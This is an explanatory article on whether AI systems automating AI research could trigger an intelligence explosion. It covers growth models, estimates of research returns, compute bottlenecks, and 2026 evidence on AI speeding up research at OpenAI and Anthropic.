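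Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the ratio this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They calculate that if *r* stayed at the values found in earlier research and no other bottleneck emerged, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. On any curve of this kind with *p* above 1, the growth rate has risen tenfold once nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed (year 4.5 in the table). Their curve would therefore reach infinity about two months after the tenfold increase. They don't predict this. According to Li and colleagues, they treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

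If *r* is only slightly above 1, reaching infinity can take a very long time. Li and colleagues used an illustrative spread of values for *r*. Of the cases above 1, half reach infinity within about 17 months, but 15 per cent take more than five years and 7 per cent take more than ten. The average time is infinite, because cases just above the threshold can take arbitrarily long.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, extends the equation to several kinds of research that make one another more productive, while higher output also funds more research. Growth still becomes explosive only if this feedback is strong enough. If it is only just strong enough, explosive growth may take many decades to show up in output, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the model.

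Diverting a fixed share of AI labour to other work, such as safety research, lowers *k* but not the exponent *p*, so it only delays the singularity, whereas diverting a share that grows with capability lowers *p* itself. Using a value of *r* a little below 1.4, Li and colleagues found that diverting 47 per cent of the AI workforce when capability has risen tenfold, and 85 per cent when it has risen a thousandfold, would turn the singularity into ordinary exponential growth.

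The weakest step in the derivation is probably L = CA, which treats doubling the number of copies of a system as equivalent to making the system twice as useful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, efficiency determines how much AI labour a chip supplies, while capability determines what share of research tasks AI can do at all. Each has its own returns, and acceleration lasts only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the supply of AI labour grows but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks.

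Ord, by contrast, regards the model as something of a lower bound. He says that because *A* stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, but AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. His view is reasonable if AI can already do every research task. Tadepalli's objection matters as long as some tasks still need people, and in his model some always do.

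### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Tadepalli's model, dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in finite time, so he treats self-sustaining acceleration and a finite-time singularity as the same thing. Ord shows that this result depends on using a power of *A*, and that under other equations growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

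Ord replaces kA^p with a general rule, f(A), for the speed of improvement at each level A. Each small gain takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed, and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time needed. If the total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, there is a singularity. The speed must also stay above zero at every level, or improvement stops.

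His main example is dA/dt = A log A, using natural logarithms, in which the percentage growth rate is the logarithm of *A*. If *A* starts at 2 and time is in years, the first four doublings take about 8.3, 4.9, 3.5 and 2.7 months. Growth is faster than exponential because the doubling times shrink, but their sum has no upper limit, so *A* is finite at every date. It squares itself every 8.3 months, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. If dA/dt is instead A(log A)², *A* again reaches a singularity, becoming infinite at a finite date. Moravec had found nearly the same pair of results in 2003.

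Ord suggests that AI research could follow such a rule if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. He later discovered that Ray Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the singularity, had already preferred this form. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because a finite world could not produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers this middle ground narrow, since even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of it. The A log A case alone wouldn't change the debate much.

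### How long one round takes

All these equations assume that improvement is continuous, so that a better system immediately contributes to the next improvement. In practice, developers first have to design, train and deploy each new system. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time, and most of his paper concerns its effects.

Ray Solomonoff (1985) gave an early description of such a loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, and he assumed that the pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years, and it would keep falling as people bought more machines. If a year's spending at the starting prices bought as much research capacity as the whole human community had,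 his equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations have broken down. He still thought a growth factor of at least 100 was very likely in the 11-year case. He also doubted that artificial researchers would get in each other's way. Parts of one large machine can share all their information, so he expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive. In Jones's terms, that means λ is greater than 1, whereas Jones assumed it was at most 1.

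Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had reached a similar result by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. He called this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and then tried weaker ones. If total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, the curve still reached infinity. If it grew in direct proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential. None of these versions included a minimum time for each round of improvement.

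Ord uses a simpler version of Solomonoff's example. AIs design faster chips and then run on them. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, so chip speed is infinite at the end of year 4.

Now suppose every round must take at least three months. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for leading AI models can take that long or longer, and chips would presumably take longer still.

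| Chip speed (start = 1) | Year reached, no minimum | Year reached, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 256 | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| about 1 million | just under 4 | 7.75 |

The two cases are identical until year 3.75. After that, the second settles into four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth. It no longer accelerates or reaches a singularity, because each round still brings only one doubling. But growth remains extremely fast. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, reaching a million would have taken 40 years.

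Ord proves a general result for loops that run in separate rounds. *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains add up to more than any fixed limit. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the second fails, *A* stays below some limit however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and their gains raise *A* past every finite level.

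To meet the first condition, the rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it, since they never total more than two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on fail, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet, because gains can shrink from round to round and still add up without limit. But if they shrink too quickly, for example if each machine's percentage gain is only half the last one's, the loop fails this condition even if every round is instantaneous.

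Excess on one condition can't make up for a failure on the other, and Ord gives two examples that show how odd the results can be. In one loop, the *n*th round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies *A* by 2^A. In the other, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to *A*. Only the second loop has a singularity, reaching infinity after roughly a century. But if *A* starts at 1 in both, then after about two years and a month it is more than 600 digits long in the first loop and about 3 in the second, so the first would be far more alarming to live through.

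Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose a system's *A* starts at 2 and is squared once a year. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its average doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. This resembles the chip example, where each doubling took half as long as the last, but here each round still takes a year, and *A* is 65,536 after four years. A falling doubling time is therefore evidence of acceleration but not of a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI laboratories to report their generation times.

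This is why Ord thinks acceleration without a singularity is the default form of faster-than-exponential growth. Growth accelerates in this way only if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last or takes less time. A singularity requires the time per round to fall to zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Jones's equation by assuming that an improvement adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. *A* then never becomes infinite in finite time, however short the delay or large *r* is. With *r* a little below 1.4 and a delay of three months, the number of digits in *A* doubles about every six months. Growth is faster than in the chip example because a larger workforce achieves more in each round.

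Their proof doesn't cover a system with a second feedback channel that has no delay, and some loops in AI development are very short. Developers can change the software around a model (its tools, instructions and working memory) in seconds, without retraining the model. Ord answers that such loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of useful changes unless the slower parts improved too. He argues that this is plausible but doesn't prove it. He seems right that these loops can't make improvement infinite in a finite time, since even a software change takes some time to test. His argument is less reassuring about speed, because nobody has shown how much improvement the fast loops could deliver before they stall.

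### Ceilings and misleading measures

A minimum generation time limits how fast *A* can grow. Other limits restrict how high it can go. The standard way to add a ceiling is to multiply exponential growth by a factor that shrinks as *A* gets close to it:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

*K* is the ceiling. If *K* is 1,000, growth is 1 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling when *A* is 10, 50 per cent slower when *A* is 500, and 90 per cent slower when *A* is 900. A system well below its ceiling therefore grows almost as if it had none, and early measurements provide very little information about where the ceiling is.

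Ord lists several limits at which an intelligence explosion could level off. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, could lose a game from a bad enough position, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Resources impose a lower limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what is possible with its compute. Training data may lack information that people never put into words. Progress could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI system that started the process. Different intelligence explosions might therefore stop at different levels, and Ord warns against assuming that the result would be omniscient or perfectly rational.

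He combines the two kinds of limit into a sequence he thinks is plausible. While people do all the research, progress is exponential. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off near a ceiling. The equations with *p* greater than 1 might describe the second phase well, but they would not fit the later phases.

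Some measures of ability can become infinite while ability itself stays finite. A system with a 1 per cent chance of error each hour works for about 100 hours on average before making a mistake. At 0.1 per cent, it works for about 1,000 hours. If it stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite, but its hourly success rate has only risen from 99 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the apparent singularity at a black hole's event horizon in early solutions of Einstein's equations, which turned out to result from the choice of coordinates.

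He thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a similar weakness. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

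Switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove a singularity, because if *A* reaches infinity in year 4, so does its logarithm. The switch can remove acceleration, though. Ord gives the example of a measure whose monthly growth rate starts at 10 per cent and rises by 10 percentage points each month. After a year the measure has risen more than a thousandfold, and its growth is faster than exponential, but its logarithm grows more slowly than an exponential. Chalmers's worry that the choice of scale can decide the argument therefore applies more to claims about acceleration than to claims about a singularity.

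Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on how the self-improvement loop behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. An exponent above 1 today is some evidence that acceleration will continue, but the exponent could fall later. Ord recommends also tracking how the exponent changes and how far developers can shorten each round of improvement. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

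Even so, he does not intend his paper to reassure. If AI made research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, chip speeds that used to double every two years would double about every ten weeks. They would grow 32-fold a year, twice as much as in the example with the three-month minimum. Safety researchers and governments would have one year to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken ten.

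## What could hold the feedback loop back?

An AI research loop with fixed compute keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which means that its returns to research, *r*, stay above 1. Nobody can measure *r* for AI systems that do all their own research, because no such systems exist. Economists and forecasters have estimated it from fields where people did the work. Most of their central estimates for software fall between about 0.8 and 4, so the loop might or might not keep accelerating. These estimates also mostly come from periods when researchers had increasing amounts of compute.

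### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across various industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising while the percentage gain per researcher fell sharply. In their best-known example, which Thorstad used against Bostrom, doubling chip density took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

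Even so, *r* can be above 1. An eighteenfold increase is about four doublings of effort. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density, and *r* was about 5. In the whole US economy, productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.2 per cent, so *r* was about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a self-improvement loop would accelerate with the chip industry's *r* and slow down with the economy's.

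Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) showed in *Estimating Idea Production* that this kind of division can be unreliable. It works only if research effort and its results have both settled into steady exponential growth. In the US data, the two also rise almost in step, so 66 years of figures are only about as useful as three for separating λ (how well research scales with more researchers) from β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). They couldn't rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

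Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains into the compute each new version saved, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran per day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an *r* of 2.4. A statistical model that also used the timing of the gains gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The better method's estimate for chess is slightly below the threshold instead of well above it, but the error is too large to be sure that the true value is below.

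For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of published authors. They started from a very wide range of possible values for *r* and narrowed it with this single observation.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
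| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers have the highest *r* even though computer vision improved much faster. The figures imply that the number of authors working on SAT solvers grew by only about 8 per cent a year, compared with more than 60 per cent in computer vision. Estimates like these depend heavily on who counts as a researcher in the field, and Erdil and colleagues had too little data to test their choice.

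Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, relied more on judgement. They collected efficiency doubling times for image recognition, translation, game playing and language models, and gave most weight to language models. They started with about eight months for training, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and an informal estimate of about four months for the cost of running a finished model. They thought eight months was too slow, because it leaves out gains from fine-tuning and prompting, and four months too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on six months for both, compared this with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4.

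Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is less favourable to an explosion. He calculated that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, giving an *r* of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, though he warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

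A month earlier, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) had found, in a rough calculation, that the feedback loops of the time were too weak to sustain acceleration on their own but appeared to be getting stronger. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because his condition describes where growth is heading as AI takes over more of the work.

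### Experiments need compute

In most of these fields, researchers had more computing power every year. In a software-only feedback loop, the number of AI researchers grows, but the number of chips they share for experiments does not.

Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour. If the extra researchers can save compute by choosing tests more carefully or running them on smaller models, labour and compute are substitutes. If every idea needs a large test run before anyone can trust it, they are complements, and most of the extra ideas have to wait for compute. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much effective research effort increases when labour rises and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

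| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, a loop with fixed compute can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

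The estimate of σ uses 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips were getting cheaper relative to salaries. A laboratory that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and the size of this response gives σ. The result was 2.58, which indicates that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

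They then tried a version in which laboratories need experiments close to the size of their best models. These models were growing so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even though chips were getting cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

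The data can't settle which version is right. The first uses more reliable figures, but if it were correct, taking model size into account should not have changed the answer. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This is a serious problem because it in effect holds constant the number of large experiments, which is what the model is about. The first result is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but it isn't clear that they are for the question the paper asks.

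Eth and Davidson think the loop could continue despite the shortage of compute, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. But if an idea's value shows only on a model that uses as much compute as the current best, each test still takes up the same share of the chips. Researchers could also run a thousand times as many tests if they could trust results from models a thousand times smaller. That would be a one-time gain, though, unless AI systems kept getting better at predicting results on large models from results on small ones.

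Tadepalli's estimate leaves out experimental compute. If σ is below 1 in the relevant sense, an *r* of 1.07, or even 4, is not enough.

### Some algorithms pay off only at scale

Limited compute may also reduce the benefit of a discovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. They estimated that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The main examples are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Developers who kept building larger models gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while algorithms for small models improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware.

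Historical estimates of *r* would be too high for a loop that runs through software alone if they credit research with gains that also required more chips. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for today's largest run, but would cut it by 90% in a run a thousand times larger. A laboratory that keeps buying chips will eventually see a tenfold gain, while one with a fixed number of chips will see only a twofold gain. Anyone measuring the first laboratory's progress may credit the whole tenfold gain to research.

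Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect in their data on published models and found it negligible. But newer models tend to be larger, which makes the effects of age and size hard to separate. Retraining gives better evidence because it isolates each innovation, although Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from their experiments to the largest models.

Forethought generally argues that an intelligence explosion is plausible, but it accepts that this bottleneck could block one. In its example, algorithms improve only half as fast when training compute stays fixed, which halves *r*. Halving Eth and Davidson's range gives 0.5 to 2, and halving Tadepalli's estimate gives about 0.54. This bottleneck and the shortage of experiments seem the most serious of those proposed, because they could stop the acceleration as well as delay it.

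### Data, judgement and retraining

Data is a less convincing obstacle. Part of software progress is learning more from the same data, so the loop doesn't need an ever larger supply. It does need better data, and developers currently get much of that from human experts. Once AI systems surpass those experts, they will have to produce the better examples themselves, and there will be no tutorials for the techniques they invent. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 8, 4 and 2 months, making each take 50 per cent longer changes this to 12, 6 and 3 months, and the pace still quickens. But if the penalty grew, so that the first took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 12 months and the pace would not quicken. Forethought gives reasons to expect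 the penalty to stay roughly constant, but no measurements.

Research judgement, such as choosing which of twenty ideas deserves a month of compute, may be harder to automate than coding. Forethought notes that developers have abundant examples of code but few of good research taste. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) assume that human judgement is indispensable where data are sparse, but they don't test this. Tadepalli is more optimistic about AI's ability to take over tasks. He puts the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though his interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. His calculation uses METR's time horizon and assumes that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for AI. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The assumption about task length may be wrong for judgement, because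 an experienced researcher can draw on years of work to reject a bad project in a minute. An AI with better judgement than any person would speed up the loop, but Tadepalli models this only as a gain in efficiency.

Retraining a model from scratch takes time, and the previous models have to do the research until the new one is ready. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the delay. If training runs initially last 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long. Progress still accelerates because developers can use some of the efficiency gains to shorten the next run, but Ord's analysis implies that this can't continue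 forever if each run has a minimum length. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the whole interval before an improvement raises research productivity, of which training is only a part, and notes that human review and experimental capacity may become tighter limits as the volume of work rises.

### How hardware and the wider economy could help

A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself could still be part of a larger loop that is strong enough. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, with an *r* of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Neither loop would accelerate alone. But when cumulative research doubles in both fields, software becomes 1.6 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as fast, which together supply 2.3 times as much AI labour. The next doubling takes only twice as much research, so it comes sooner. In this simple case, the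 two values of *r* add up, and the combined loop accelerates if their sum is above 1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also counts the extra research that higher output pays for. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

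New chips would relieve the two compute bottlenecks, since laboratories could run more experiments and train the larger models that some algorithms need. But chip factories take years to build, and chip research may not keep its historical *r* of about 5 as transistors approach the size of atoms. Better hardware therefore makes eventual acceleration more likely, but it does much less to support an explosion that takes only months.

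### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Governments and safety researchers may care less about whether *r* is above 1 than about how much AI progress happens in the first year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this for the period after AI fully automates AI research. They give about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they will compress more than ten. A year of progress means the total from compute and software together, at recent rates. If software had supplied half of that total, it would need to improve by six years' worth at its recent rate to match three years of total progress on its own.

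The result depends mainly on four assumptions. One is *r*, set at 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, according to Tadepalli's comparison. The others are how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how quickly additional AI workers get in each other's way, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

The initial speed-up may matter more than *r*. A steady sixfold speed-up would deliver six years of software improvement in one year without any acceleration. A loop that slows down can also do so very gradually. In Erdil and colleagues' chess estimates, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, so *r* is below 1 and the growth rate falls as software improves. But if AI did all the research and had enough compute for experiments, the growth rate would halve only after efficiency had risen nearly 4,000-fold. An *r* slightly below 1 would therefore rule out endless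 acceleration, but software could still make several years of progress in one year.

The limits of software are the most speculative part of the estimate. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the answers. On the forum LessWrong, one of the authors agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations, which would make a very large explosion more likely than they had estimated. To illustrate a millionfold improvement, they describe going from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. They call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers.

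## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems now do a large and growing amount of the research work at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the pace of progress on benchmarks also seems to have roughly doubled since October 2025, and outside reviewers think AI caused most of the increase. Each of these claims is harder to check than the one before. Even if all are true, the feedback loop might still be too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own.

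### How much research AI does

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 working days of effort by coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) for every eight hours of human labour. In June the agents had still supplied less effort than people.

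These figures measure effort, and an agent can spend a whole day on something nobody uses, so success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

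Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, and agents have an independent 46 per cent chance of succeeding at each. They would complete the project without help only 2 per cent of the time. They could still save a lot of time if a researcher checked each step and fixed the failures, so AI can speed up research considerably while fully automating very little of it. Help Net Security reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities and assess results, and that agents rarely did high-level planning.

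Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It estimated the share at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how generously they grade could change the figure even if Claude's role stayed the same.

Cunningham and colleagues collected several other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code isn't necessarily better. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models released in 2025. On benchmarks, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but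 they fail most complex debugging problems. Outside the companies, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects autonomously, and found weaknesses in judgement and execution.

OpenAI also rates its own models for dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public with that rating, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell short of the threshold. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, "High" meant that a model helped every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. A higher level, "Critical", was for systems that could improve themselves without people. The rating is therefore OpenAI's judgement of how useful the model is as an assistant and doesn't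 estimate how much research has sped up.

### Why asking researchers doesn't settle it

People who use AI can be badly wrong about how much it helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for 246 programming tasks. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the 16 experienced developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed that they had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026, but the developers' error is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

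In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed gains can exceed gains in value because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might make ten charts in the time that one used to take but need only two of them, so the value of the work would rise much less than the speed.

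Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, concluding that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the staffing answer implies that the agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. The gain is smaller if output grows less than proportionally with staff. These answers are still guesses by people who use the tools, but having to say what they would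 give up may discourage exaggeration.

### Has progress become faster?

The most common public measure of AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration. In a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog *Noahpinion*, the writer Ramez Naam argued, partly from this steady rise, that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent. He also interpreted OpenAI's data as showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. The blog later summarised his other arguments, that each increase in AI capability should produce a smaller speed-up in research and that continued acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money.

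Two months later, METR published a report based on data Naam couldn't have seen. From mid-August to late October, its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their conclusion that the company had made about two years of progress, at the historical rate, in one year.

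The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index. METR's broader judgement was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if they were really improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The unreleased models explain much of the difference from Naam's reading. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. Public scores may therefore show an acceleration only months after it starts. METR's report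 covers only Anthropic, which may also have sped up while the industry's best public score kept rising at the same rate.

METR gave two reasons the figure could be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving fastest on those tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

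If the estimate is right, software progress probably more than doubled in speed. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If compute and software had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and the contribution from compute stayed the same, software progress would have to become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

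### Did AI cause it?

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration it saw in October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff told the reviewers that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

With training compute ruled out, other possible causes remain, such as more staff, more experiments, better data or a new training method that would have worked just as well without AI. METR had access to evidence on many of these, including headcount, records of who had contributed to which advances, and Anthropic's spending on agents. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it. The public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found informative. Readers can check that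 METR considered the right kinds of evidence, but they have to trust its account of what that evidence showed.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to conclude that the acceleration was substantial, so the reviewers are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for.

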